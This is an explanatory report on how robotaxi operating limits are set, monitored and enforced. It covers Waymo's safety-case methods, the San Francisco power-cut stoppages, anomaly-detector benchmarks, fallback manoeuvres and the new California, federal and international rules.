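*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises safety standards for focusing on hazards that engineers have identified and for assuming that a human supervises the vehicle. The risk assessment in ISO 26262, for instance, depends partly on how well the people involved could avoid the harm. A driver may be able to brake when a system misjudges a puddle, but there is nobody in an empty robotaxi to do so.

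### What UL 4600 asks of a safety case

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its newest edition, the third, added lorries in March 2023 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Developers who follow the standard must produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment.

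A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each. For the sample water rule, one claim might be that the car never enters water deeper than 15 centimetres. The argument would be that the depth check stops the car in time, and the evidence would be trials at pools of measured depth, at different speeds and in different light. A good safety case would also address the objection that the map is wrong after a road has washed away.

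UL 4600 specifies the topics a developer must address and provides long lists of prompts about possible hazards. These make it harder to forget a topic, but they have the same limits as an ODD, which is also a list. The standard doesn't set a maximum water depth or crash rate, so two developers could both follow it and accept very different risks.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the safety case itself. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes itself as a methods paper. It divides hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot between sensors, come from the vehicle's design. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, and in-service operational hazards come from running the service. The method assumes that Waymo can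 identify a "sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards", which is the assumption Koopman challenges.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo approves new software or operation in a new city. The company checks each release against twelve criteria, including predicted collisions, cybersecurity, obedience to traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians. Specialists report on each criterion, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Waymo withholds the numerical targets and doesn't claim that the criteria are sufficient by themselves.

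Under this method, the Safety Board controls residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, partly by limiting what each approval covers. It can leave a condition such as denser fog out of the ODD, release the software gradually, or cap the miles the fleet may drive. It can also divide those miles unequally between cities. In Waymo's example, an ODD allows the same rainfall in two cities, but one gets more rain. The rainier city then carries a different risk under the same limit, so the Board may allow it fewer miles.

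One criterion, "impeded progress", covers cars that stop or get stranded where they shouldn't. Waymo predicts the frequency or duration of these events relative to how much the cars drive, and compares it with a target. But an average like this can hide a mass stoppage. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the San Francisco power cut, when the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. Over a year at that mileage, that many stops is about 15 per million miles, whether they all happen in one evening or are spread out at about four a day, which would barely disturb a city.

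The published criterion allows the target to depend on fleet size, but it doesn't include how many cars stop at once. It is also only in the behavioural group, whereas remote assistance is in the operational group. Waymo's other checks might catch this problem, including separate reviews of whether its operations and incident management are ready, but none of the published material shows whether any of them covered a city-wide power cut.

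In November 2025, a month before the power cut, Waymo (2025) announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. The auditors reviewed documents, interviewed staff and spent several days watching remote assistants work. According to Waymo, they found that both programmes followed an industry consortium's best practices, and that the safety case programme also met ISO 15026-2, a standard for structured assurance arguments.

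This audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process, but it doesn't establish that the safety case's conclusions are true. Remote assistants can follow every recommended practice on a normal day and still be too few in a power cut. TÜV SÜD had also evaluated Waymo's programme for first responders, yet San Francisco's dispatchers mostly waited on hold during the outage. Waymo stressed in its announcement that its cars don't rely solely on a remote assistant's answer, but two months later a car in Austin passed a school bus after an assistant answered wrongly.

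### The missing premise about power cuts

Waymo explained after the power cut that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes ask for confirmation. Set out in full, the argument that this puts power cuts inside the ODD might run as follows:

1. A power cut turns traffic signals dark.
2. A car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop.
3. A car can cross a four-way stop safely, if necessary after a remote assistant confirms that it may go.
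4. Power cuts are therefore inside the ODD.

Each of the three premises is roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The third premise is about one car, and a power cut affects hundreds of cars at the same time. The argument needs another premise, that remote assistants can still answer promptly when all those cars request help at once. It also depends on the power cut not affecting anything else the cars need, such as the mobile network and room to leave the junction.

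Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which supports the third premise but not the missing one, because a car that crossed after a long wait counts as a success. Safety engineers Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) had already described this gap in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They discussed the argument that a developer can keep risk low by responding quickly to each unusual event, and warned that it must deal with "correlated activation of edge cases", meaning many cars meeting the same rare problem at the same time.

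The missing premise may once have been true. Waymo said it set up its confirmation process during early deployment and was now adapting it to the size of its fleet, according to Carrier Management (2025). Adding more cars can thus make a safety case wrong even if the cars themselves don't change. Koopman and Missy Cummings told the outlet that operators should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

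Waymo could state the premise explicitly as a limit on fleet size. If each car meets a dark signal every two minutes and each answer takes an assistant two minutes, then by the staffing formula used earlier, 70 assistants can keep up with 700 cars that ask for help at 10% of dark signals, but with only 140 cars that ask at 50%. Mock disaster drills, which Koopman recommended to Axios, would show which figures are realistic.

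Waymo has instead tried to make the premise unnecessary by sending its cars information about a regional outage so that they no longer send requests at dark signals. The new argument depends on the company learning of an outage and its extent before requests accumulate. In San Francisco, it would have had about five hours between the first dark signals at noon and the surge at 5 pm. If an earthquake cut the power during the evening rush hour, it might have only minutes.

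## Detecting and enforcing the limits during a trip

A written limit has no effect unless the operator or the car enforces it. An operator can use a forecast to keep a car in the depot hours before a storm, and a map update can reroute a car minutes before it reaches a closed street. The car's sensors may have only a few seconds to recognise deep water. A car that meets conditions beyond its ODD can slow down, ask a remote assistant for help or stop.

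### Forecasts, geofences and map updates

Withdrawing the fleet works even if the cars' perception is poor. But a forecast covers a whole city for hours, while the danger may be limited to one underpass for 20 minutes. Official alerts can also come too late, as in Atlanta, where a Waymo car got stuck before any flash flood alert was issued. An operator can shorten the delay by using rain readings from its own cars to trigger a withdrawal.

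A geofence, a boundary on the map that the operator tells its cars not to cross, is more precise, but it depends on someone reporting the problem and on the cars receiving the update. Suppose a different robotaxi reaches a closed freeway lane every five minutes, and each one mistakenly enters it. If the geofence takes 20 minutes to reach the fleet after the first error, about four more cars will enter the lane, compared with probably none if it takes two minutes.

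The operator also needs a rule that lets cars already inside a new fence drive out, because if they all stop, they block the streets the fence is supposed to clear. A car that has lost its connection cannot receive new fences, so it should rely less on its map as the last update gets older.

### Monitoring the ODD from inside the car

An on-board monitor compares current conditions with the ODD. Position, speed and time of day are easy to check, but snowfall and water depth are not. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out what a developer must show to claim that a car leaves its ODD safely. The car has to measure conditions such as road type and snowfall correctly, recognise when they fall outside the ODD, and then manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition. If these steps independently succeed 95%, 99% and 98% of the time, all three succeed about 92% of the time. The paper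 suggests tracking the share of snowfalls that the car misses, to check that the safety argument still holds.

A car's limits also shrink when something breaks. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes a scheme by Colwell and colleagues in which health monitors report faults and a manager program narrows the ODD to match. Another monitor checks whether the car is still within the narrower limits, and a supervisor program chooses how it should drive. A car that lost its radar, for example, might keep driving on dry roads but not in fog.

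Researchers have tested other monitors in different ways:

- *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) learns readable rules from data about when an object detector works reliably. Its researchers compared the rules with decision trees and neural networks that predict the same failures. An engineer can check a readable rule for mistakes, which is much harder with a neural network.
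- Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four vision-language models on their own dataset and on Mapillary Vistas, a public set of street images. The models had no training for this task, so an operator could add a new condition by rewriting the prompt. Tests on images cannot show whether the car would respond in time.
- *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) connects the monitor to the driving. When the car violates a safety requirement, the system can switch it from full to limited autonomous driving or to an emergency stop. A remote safety driver can request either change too. The newer *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a monitor of the car's functions with one for anomalies.

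*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of camera-guided aircraft landing, points out that the ODD and the training data have different boundaries, which is why the anomaly monitor is necessary. A dry street at noon is inside most ODDs, even if there is a sofa in the road that resembles nothing in the training data. A flooded lane may be outside the ODD but look like ordinary wet asphalt.

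### How detectors of unfamiliar input work

Engineers call sensor data "out-of-distribution" when it is unlike the training data. Most detectors of such data give each pixel or lidar point an anomaly score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) reviews the main methods.

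The simplest method uses the network's *confidence*. For each pixel, the network gives a probability *pₖ* to every class it knows, such as road, car or person, and the anomaly score is

*s = 1 − max pₖ*

If the network gives "road" 55%, "car" 30% and "person" 15%, the score is 0.45. The score takes almost no computation, but it fails when the network gives a wrong label a high probability.

*Feature distance* uses the list of numbers *z* with which the network describes part of an image before naming it. The Mahalanobis distance from a known class is

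*d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))*

where *μ* is the class's average in the training data and *Σ* describes how its features vary together. A deviation therefore counts for more in a feature that hardly ever varies. In a new city, though, ordinary roads may also be far from the training average.

*Ensemble disagreement* gives a higher score when several copies of a network give different outputs for the same scene. Filos and colleagues used it to warn of planning errors. *Reconstruction error* uses a second network to redraw the image from the first network's labels. If the first network labelled a fallen tree as road, the second draws bare asphalt, and the tree shows up as a difference between the two images. Both methods need a lot of extra computing.

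Developers can improve these scores by pasting animals and other objects into the network's training images and training it to output high uncertainty for them. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, warn that the network may then learn to detect odd textures and miss a familiar object in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone in the lane instead of beside the road. They instead made over 6,000 training images by moving objects from the background of street scenes onto the road.

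### Measured performance on road anomalies

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known benchmark for these detectors. Its main test has 100 street images from the web with objects such as animals or unknown vehicles. The table combines results from that paper with newer ones from Mu and colleagues. The last column gives the share of normal pixels that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

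| Detector | Method | Average precision | Normal pixels flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (2021 test) | Confidence | 28.0 | 72.0 |
| Mahalanobis (2021 test) | Feature distance | 20.0 | 87.0 |
| Ensemble (2021 test) | Disagreement | 17.7 | 91.1 |
| Image resynthesis (2021 test) | Reconstruction | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Maximised entropy (2021 test) | Confidence, with added anomalies in training | 85.5 | 15.0 |
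| UNO (2024) | Scores for whole objects | 96.3 | 2.0 |
| LARAD (2026) | Scores for whole objects, plus layout | 96.6 | 2.5 |

The improvement since 2021 is large, but a detector with a good pixel score can still miss objects. The best 2021 detector missed 85 of the 262 anomalous regions, even though it only had to cover about a quarter of a region to be counted as finding it. It also marked 413 false regions, about four per image. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment".

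A detector that does well on one test can do badly on another. PixOOD flags only 0.5% of normal pixels on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a set of small obstacles, but 54.3% on the main *SegmentMeIfYouCan* test. Another detector, LARAD, flags 11.6% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weakness there to its reliance on layout, which makes it less sensitive to tiny isolated objects.

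Lidar detectors started out much less accurate. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, recorded objects such as chairs and surfboards on roads with a 128-beam lidar. The best of five existing methods, an ensemble of three networks, had an average precision of 5 out of 100. In one scan, a network classified a chair as a vehicle with almost complete confidence. That particular mistake might do little harm because planners avoid vehicles too, but a planner may also wrongly predict that the chair will move.

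*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) raised the average precision on the same test to 61. Its detector flags 3.3% of normal points at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous ones. In a scan of about 100,000 points, where an object on the road might account for 50, it would flag about 48 of the object's points and 3,300 normal ones. After grouping points into objects, it matched only 26% of the anomalous objects with at least half overlap.

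Bad weather makes anomaly detectors less accurate. Xia, Yu and colleagues collected 250 clear-weather images and 218 showing rain, snow, fog, sandstorms or night for *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025). RPL, a leading detector, wrongly flagged 44% of normal pixels as anomalies in clear weather and 61% in the other images. Its performance fell most in rain, blizzards and sandstorms. Some of the gap may come from differences between the scenes. *ClimaOoD* (2025), which used computer-generated scenes, found smaller losses, with average precision falling by 3 to 5 points in tunnels and at night.

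However, a detector doesn't need to flag every change. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) found that light fog was hard to detect but barely reduced the accuracy of the networks it tested. False alarms in a new place are a bigger problem. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) reports that models trained on German streets raised many false alarms on Indian roads, and more at night. An operator entering a new city will therefore probably need to retrain its detector.

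### Why most alarms are false

Pixel scores don't give the rate of false alarms per scene, which is what determines how often a car reacts. Suppose a detector checks one scene a second, 1 scene in 10,000 is outside the limits, and the detector catches 95% of those while raising false alarms in 1% of normal scenes. The chance that an alarm is real is

*(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.94%*

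In a million scenes, the detector catches 95 of the 100 real exits and raises 9,999 false alarms. A fleet of 800 cars would have eight false alarms every second.

Combining several checks can help a great deal. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a real exit by 0.95/0.01, or 95. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 105 after one alarm. A second independent alarm raises the chance of a real exit to 47%, and a third to 99%. The table compares some rules by the share of real exits they catch (first column of figures) and their false alarms per million scenes (second column).

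| Rule for raising an alarm | Exits caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| At least three of five checks, independent errors | 99.9% | 10 | 91% |
| At least three of five checks, identical errors | 95% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both of two sensors, independent errors | 90% | 100 | 47% |
| Both of two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | 90% | 1,081 | 8% |
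| Either of two sensors, independent errors | 99.8% | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Averaging over several camera frames looks like the best option and adds little delay, but it doesn't help if every frame contains the same error. Five frames at ten frames a second take half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. Errors often repeat in successive frames, as with pedestrians in fog, and smooth water may look like asphalt until the car reaches its edge.

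A second sensor of a different kind is more likely to make different mistakes. Even so, if just 10% of each sensor's false alarms occur in both at once because of glare or spray, the share of alarms that are real falls from 47% to 8%. Copies of one network are even less independent. Nekrasov and colleagues found that their ensemble reduced false positives because its members' outputs sometimes differed, but individual members still labelled many anomalies as normal with high confidence.

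A forecast can also help the detector. If 1 scene in 50 is outside the limits during a cloudburst, 66% of the same detector's alarms are real. If the rain also raises the detector's false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, that share drops to 28%. This is still 30 times the share on an ordinary day, so an operator could reasonably make its cars react more strongly to alarms during a storm.

When most alarms are false, the first response should cause little delay. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h for 200 metres adds 3.6 seconds, and it cuts the car's kinetic energy by 36% and its stopping distance on a wet road by about a third. Over a million scenes, or 278 hours of driving at one scene per second, slowing for every false alarm would add 10 hours, while stopping for two minutes each time would add 333. The car can slow gently after one alarm and respond more strongly only when several checks indicate a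 problem.

The car can also change how it detects ordinary objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines setting separate confidence thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand, with a statistical bound on the expected share of missed objects. A lower threshold in fog helps the car detect fainter objects, but the car must identify the weather correctly to choose the right threshold.

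A trained detector also needs separate evidence that it is safe. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors from its method for this reason, and argues that each would need its own operational design domain (ODD). Simple checks, such as a rain sensor, avoid much of this problem, but they cannot recognise objects such as a sofa in the road.

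### More remote staff or fewer questions?

If a car is still unsure after slowing down, it can ask a remote assistant. The power cut in San Francisco started a dispute over how much cars should rely on this help. Missy Cummings, the former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, said the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup capacity for a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail. In her view, remote staff exist for the moments when the system doesn't respond as it should. But Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told CBS News that less human intervention would make the cars safer.

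The answer depends on how much a human check improves the decision and how long it takes. Suppose a car would misjudge 1 in 10,000 crossings on its own and 1 in 50,000 with an assistant, and each mistake costs $1 million on average. The check is then worth

*(1/10,000 − 1/50,000) × $1,000,000 = $80*

A ten-second wait at an ordinary junction does far less harm than the check is meant to prevent, but a 20-minute wait that blocks an ambulance could do far more. A company that is right to require the check on a normal day can therefore be wrong to keep requiring it in a blackout.

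The evidence partly supports both positions. A human assistant's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus in Austin, so a human check doesn't always make a decision safer. But Waymo's planner could also wrongly slow for a flooded lane instead of stopping, and a car that is confident in such a mistake won't ask for help. Riggs blames a rule requiring a 5G connection, but having a connection doesn't require a car to wait in a junction for an answer.

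More staff cannot help a car that has no signal. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) notes that patchy coverage can split the area where remote driving works into "ODD-Islands". Patchy coverage also limits where a car can handle conditions that require an assistant's answer. Backup capacity therefore has to include a second network as well as extra staff. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and overwhelmed retrieval crews together.

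Waymo disclosed in March 2026 that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, but this figure alone doesn't show whether that is enough. If the number has stayed constant, the fleet grew from about 36 cars per assistant in December 2025 to 64 in November 2026, which could be safe if each car now requests help less often. Waymo acknowledged "response delays" in the power cut but didn't say how long they lasted. An average response time alone could hide a long delay. If 99 requests take ten seconds each and one takes 15 minutes, the average is about 19 seconds, although one car has blocked a street for 15 minutes.

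### When each fallback is the hazard

A car that gets no answer, or has no time to wait for one, needs a fallback. It can stop where it is, pull over, clear the junction before stopping, or return to the depot. Each is the safest choice in some conditions and dangerous in others.

| Fallback | Suits | Becomes the hazard when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | A car that cannot see or steer, or may have hit someone | Traffic is fast, water is rising, or the lane is the only way through for an ambulance |
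| Pull over | A car that can still see beside and behind itself | Someone is under or next to the car, or the kerb lane is flooded |
| Clear the junction | A car that can see cross-traffic and has space on the far side | The exit is full, or an officer or emergency vehicle needs the junction clear |
| Return to the depot | A working car that is approaching a limit | The route is flooded or jammed, or the depot has no power |

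Whether a car should stop in its lane or pull over depends heavily on the traffic. Suppose it would wait 20 minutes for rescue on an elevated ring road, where 30 vehicles a minute approach in its lane and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it. The total risk of being hit is about 0.6%, so if the road's edge is safe, pulling over is better when the chance of crashing on the way is lower than that. On a street with one vehicle a minute, the risk of staying put is 0.02%, so a car with damaged sensors should probably stay where it is. If a person might be under the car, it should not move, whatever the traffic, as the Cruise crash showed.

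A car that is already in a junction with a dark traffic signal should usually clear the junction, because stopping there blocks several streams of traffic at once. Before entering, it should wait behind the stop line until there is room on the far side, so that it never has to choose between stopping in the middle and pushing through.

The car has more options if it starts the manoeuvre early. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites Lee and colleagues (2024), who showed that both the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the car stops affect safety after a fault. At 50 km/h, a car with ten seconds' warning has 139 metres to find a side street, while a car with two seconds' warning has 28 metres, which is less than it needs to stop on a wet road.

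Returning to the depot keeps a single car out of the way, but a whole fleet heading for the same few depots can cause a jam. Some of Waymo's facilities also lost electricity in the San Francisco power cut. An operator can reduce both problems by arranging parking places across the city in advance and sending each car to the nearest one it can reach without crossing a flooded street or a dark junction.

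## How regulators enforce operating limits

A regulator can intervene when an operator sets its limits too wide or fails to keep its cars inside them. Before a service opens, the California DMV approves the conditions in which the company may operate, and it can narrow them later. NHTSA, the federal agency, investigates vehicles already on the road and can require a recall, but it gives no advance approval.

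### Federal recalls

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no federal standard sets how well an ADS must drive. NHTSA therefore usually acts after something has gone wrong. It can demand records from a company, and it can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Most companies file a recall themselves before NHTSA orders one, as Waymo did over how its vehicles handled floods, freeway construction and school buses.

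A recall covers the whole country, and Waymo can deliver a software fix quickly because it owns every affected car. But the company designs the remedy and can deploy it without NHTSA's prior approval. In the flood recall, Waymo chose the interim limits on where and in what weather its cars could drive, and NHTSA asked it to describe the final remedy in an amended report. A recall therefore enforces the limits the company proposes, unless NHTSA challenges them.

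NHTSA can also be slow to check a remedy. It opened its query on 6 November 2026 into whether the school-bus fix had worked, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the software.

### California's permits

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries.

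These distances are too short to show that a car is safe. Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week in late 2025, so it covered 50,000 miles roughly every four hours. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the true rate is below 60 per million miles, a limit about 40 times the human rate in the insurers' study.

Most of the proof must therefore come from the safety case, which the new rules make mandatory. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to cover malfunctions, hazards that arise without a malfunction, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The department can consult outside experts when reviewing the case.

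The company must also list the conditions in which its cars cannot drive reliably, and explain how the cars recognise dangerous weather and what they do outside their ODD. The DMV's examples include snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones, but not standing water or dark traffic signals. The company must certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD. A geofence can come close to guaranteeing this for geographic limits, but compliance with a limit on standing water depends on how well the car detects the water.

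A company with a permit needs new approval to add an area or a type of road, remove a listed restriction, change its hours, use a new model or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. It does not need approval to add cars, so it could grow from 500 to 2,000 under the same permit, although such growth helped overwhelm Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

Software updates are not on the list either, so the August 2025 update that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses would not have needed approval. Requiring approval for every update might have caught that fault, but it would also delay software fixes.

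### Emergency calls, geofences and notices

Since 1 July 2026, driverless car companies in California have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation, and the company must have staff who can stop the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The rule should prevent long waits on hold like those during the power cut, but it sets no deadline for moving the car.

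Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. If this rule had applied during the power cut, Waymo would have had to pass on the city's message about the Chinatown fire at least two minutes before the first crew arrived, which could have kept more cars away. But the rules set no deadline for clearing the area, and a car that is waiting for a remote answer or boxed in by traffic cannot leave even when ordered to.

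Police in California can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that a notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine and eventually the loss of their licence. It also warns that police need not send the DMV a copy. The adopted text does require officers to send one except after a traffic stop, when the DMV depends on the company to forward the notice.

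The DMV will also receive quarterly mileage figures and reports of "immobilisations". The mileage figures make it possible to calculate crash rates for California as a whole, but not for fog or rain. A stop counts as an immobilisation only if the car is in an active traffic lane and a human then has to retrieve it or drive it away. Of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo disclosed after the power cut, at most 63 would qualify.

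The Fourth of July gridlock in San Francisco came three days after the emergency rules took effect. In a letter to the state, Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides on Waymo's cars "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He asked for working overrides and proof that fleets can handle large incidents.

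### The November freeway order

Before April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. According to the California State Assembly, it had done so only twice, against Pony.ai after a test car hit a road divider in 2021 and against Cruise in 2023. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV could not order the company to shrink its fleet, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut. The new rules let the DMV reduce a fleet, bar driving on certain roads or in certain weather, shorten operating hours or require a person in the car.

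The DMV used this power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". A company has five days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force meanwhile. Under the old rules, the DMV could only have relied on Waymo's promises or stopped its whole service in the state.

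The order also shows that approving operating conditions in advance works only if the regulator tests whether the company can handle the hazards the company has identified. Waymo's permit already covered freeways when the company opened its freeway service in November 2025. At the time, a Waymo engineering director said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, according to *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron). Waymo knew before the launch about both kinds of situation that led to the ban a year later.

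To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data showing how it has corrected the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction if the evidence satisfies it, but the rules don't specify what evidence is enough. One possible measure is the share of closures that the cars wrongly enter. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 1 in 1,000, Waymo's cars would need to handle about 3,000 closures without an error. A hundred test cars that each met two closures a night would take 15 nights. Repeated encounters with the same closure would count for much less, because all the cars run the same software. Police traffic breaks are probably too rare for this approach, so Waymo would have to stage them.

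The California DMV may also suspend any vehicle that has an open federal recall related to its ADS. At the end of November, Waymo had no software remedy for its freeway recall, which covers its whole fleet. Read literally, the rule would let the DMV take all of Waymo's driverless cars in California off the road, although the fault affects only freeway driving. This power makes federal recalls more effective in the state, but it could discourage companies from filing them early.

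The DMV's authority ends at the state border. Waymo suspended its freeway rides in other states by its own decision, as Potter reports.

California's rules could face a challenge from the federal government or in court. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that federal law may override some of the state's design requirements, such as the two-way voice link. The freeway order is probably less vulnerable to that objection, because states traditionally regulate how vehicles operate, while the federal government regulates how companies build them.

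### The UK, the EU, the UN and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on secondary rules. As of June 2025, the government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The act aims to make driverless cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It requires approval in advance and lets regulators later suspend an authorisation or fine a company. Taxi-like services also need the local licensing authority's consent. Californian cities have no such veto. Baron reports that state senator Dave Cortese criticised this when Waymo opened its freeway service.

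Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, a national authority can approve a type of driverless vehicle before sale, but member states still control where the vehicles may operate. The regulation originally limited approvals to small series, which for cars means 1,500 of each type a year. The limit slows fleet growth, though the number of vehicles on the road can still build up over several years. In March 2025, the European Commission announced plans to relax the limit, starting with automated parking.

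UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. A UN working party completed a broader draft for driverless vehicles in January 2026, with a vote due that June. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after approval. The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals, so the new regulation would not bind Waymo there.

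China finished a draft of its mandatory safety standard for automated driving on 16 June 2026 and prepared it for final approval, according to the news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix). The standard would require a car to carry out a "reasonable" control strategy with its own systems if communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails. This addresses the suspected cause of the Wuhan stoppage more directly than California's 30-second rule does. But if stopping in the middle lane of a ring road counts as reasonable, a car could comply and still strand its passengers in fast traffic.

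### Did the remedies last?

The table shows how soon Waymo's failures recurred after a remedy.

| Problem | First incident in the recall record or federal investigation | Remedy | Next reported incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 20 April 2026, San Antonio | Interim limits, 20 April 2026 | 20 May 2026, Atlanta |
| Freeway works | 11 April 2026, Phoenix | Software update completed 29 June 2026 | October 2026 |
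| School buses | 22 September 2025, Atlanta | Software update completed 17 November 2025 | 12 January 2026, Austin |

The January school-bus incident is the earliest with a known date after the update, but others may have come before it. The table also omits Waymo's first attempt to fix the freeway problem, in April, which did not prevent the entries of 18 May.

Each recurrence shows that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but not whether the remedy reduced the risk. If a fix removes a share *f* of the incidents per mile and the fleet then drives *g* times as far, the number of incidents per week changes by a factor of

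*g(1 − f)*

If a fix prevents half of all incidents but mileage doubles, the weekly number of incidents stays the same. The Los Angeles Times similarly found that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

On freeways, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes or construction zones 13 times in the 27 weeks or so between the start of freeway service and 18 May, and 11 times in the 20 weeks between their return on 25 June and the ban. The weekly rate rose by about 14%, though this comparison, based on the public record, is rough. If freeway mileage stayed the same, the June software brought no improvement. If mileage doubled, incidents per mile fell by about 43%. Mileage probably grew, because Waymo extended freeway service to Miami in May and Austin in September, according to CBS News.

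A quiet period after a fix can also mislead. No closed-lane entries are known from the first 14 weeks after the June return. If entries were independent and had continued at the earlier rate of 13 in 27 weeks, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.1%. But the 13 entries happened on only three days. Counting each of those days as one event raises the chance to about 21%, so the quiet summer was weak evidence that the fix had worked. A dry summer would be no evidence that a fix for floods had worked.

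### Should companies have to prove more before deployment?

Phil Koopman argued after the power cut that regulators should ask for proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake. Recalls work best for faults that recur often enough for regulators to see whether the fix worked, and a city may have only one major earthquake in a generation. An earthquake could cut the power, damage the phone network and block streets at the same time, so a company's record on ordinary days is weak evidence of how its fleet would perform. A regulator could require a drill in which the company cuts off remote help to part of its fleet and measures how many cars clear the road by themselves.

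The industry's best argument against stricter proof is that delay can also lead to injuries. By Waymo's figures, its cars have had about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had, or about two fewer without the adjustment for unreported human crashes. Delaying a service that would drive a million miles could mean two or three more injury crashes, or fewer if some passengers would otherwise have taken a train. Bryant Walker Smith warned, in response to Lurie's letter, that keeping robotaxis off the road in difficult conditions is not a permanent answer, because people such as hospital staff and night cleaners still have to travel.

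Companies also object to how California judges their evidence. According to Inside Global Tech, some complained that the required safety case goes beyond the definition in UL 4600, and that outside reviewers might see confidential material. The DMV rejected the first objection and said contracts would address the second. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so a company cannot know in advance how much proof it will need. An industry association still welcomed the April rules as a "clear, workable path" to testing and deployment, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

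The argument about delay is a strong objection to keeping an existing service off the road until it can survive an earthquake, but a much weaker objection to requiring proof before a fleet grows. A company whose 500 cars had passed a drill could keep them in service while it prepared the evidence for 1,000. California could require such proof by adding fleet growth to the changes that need new approval.
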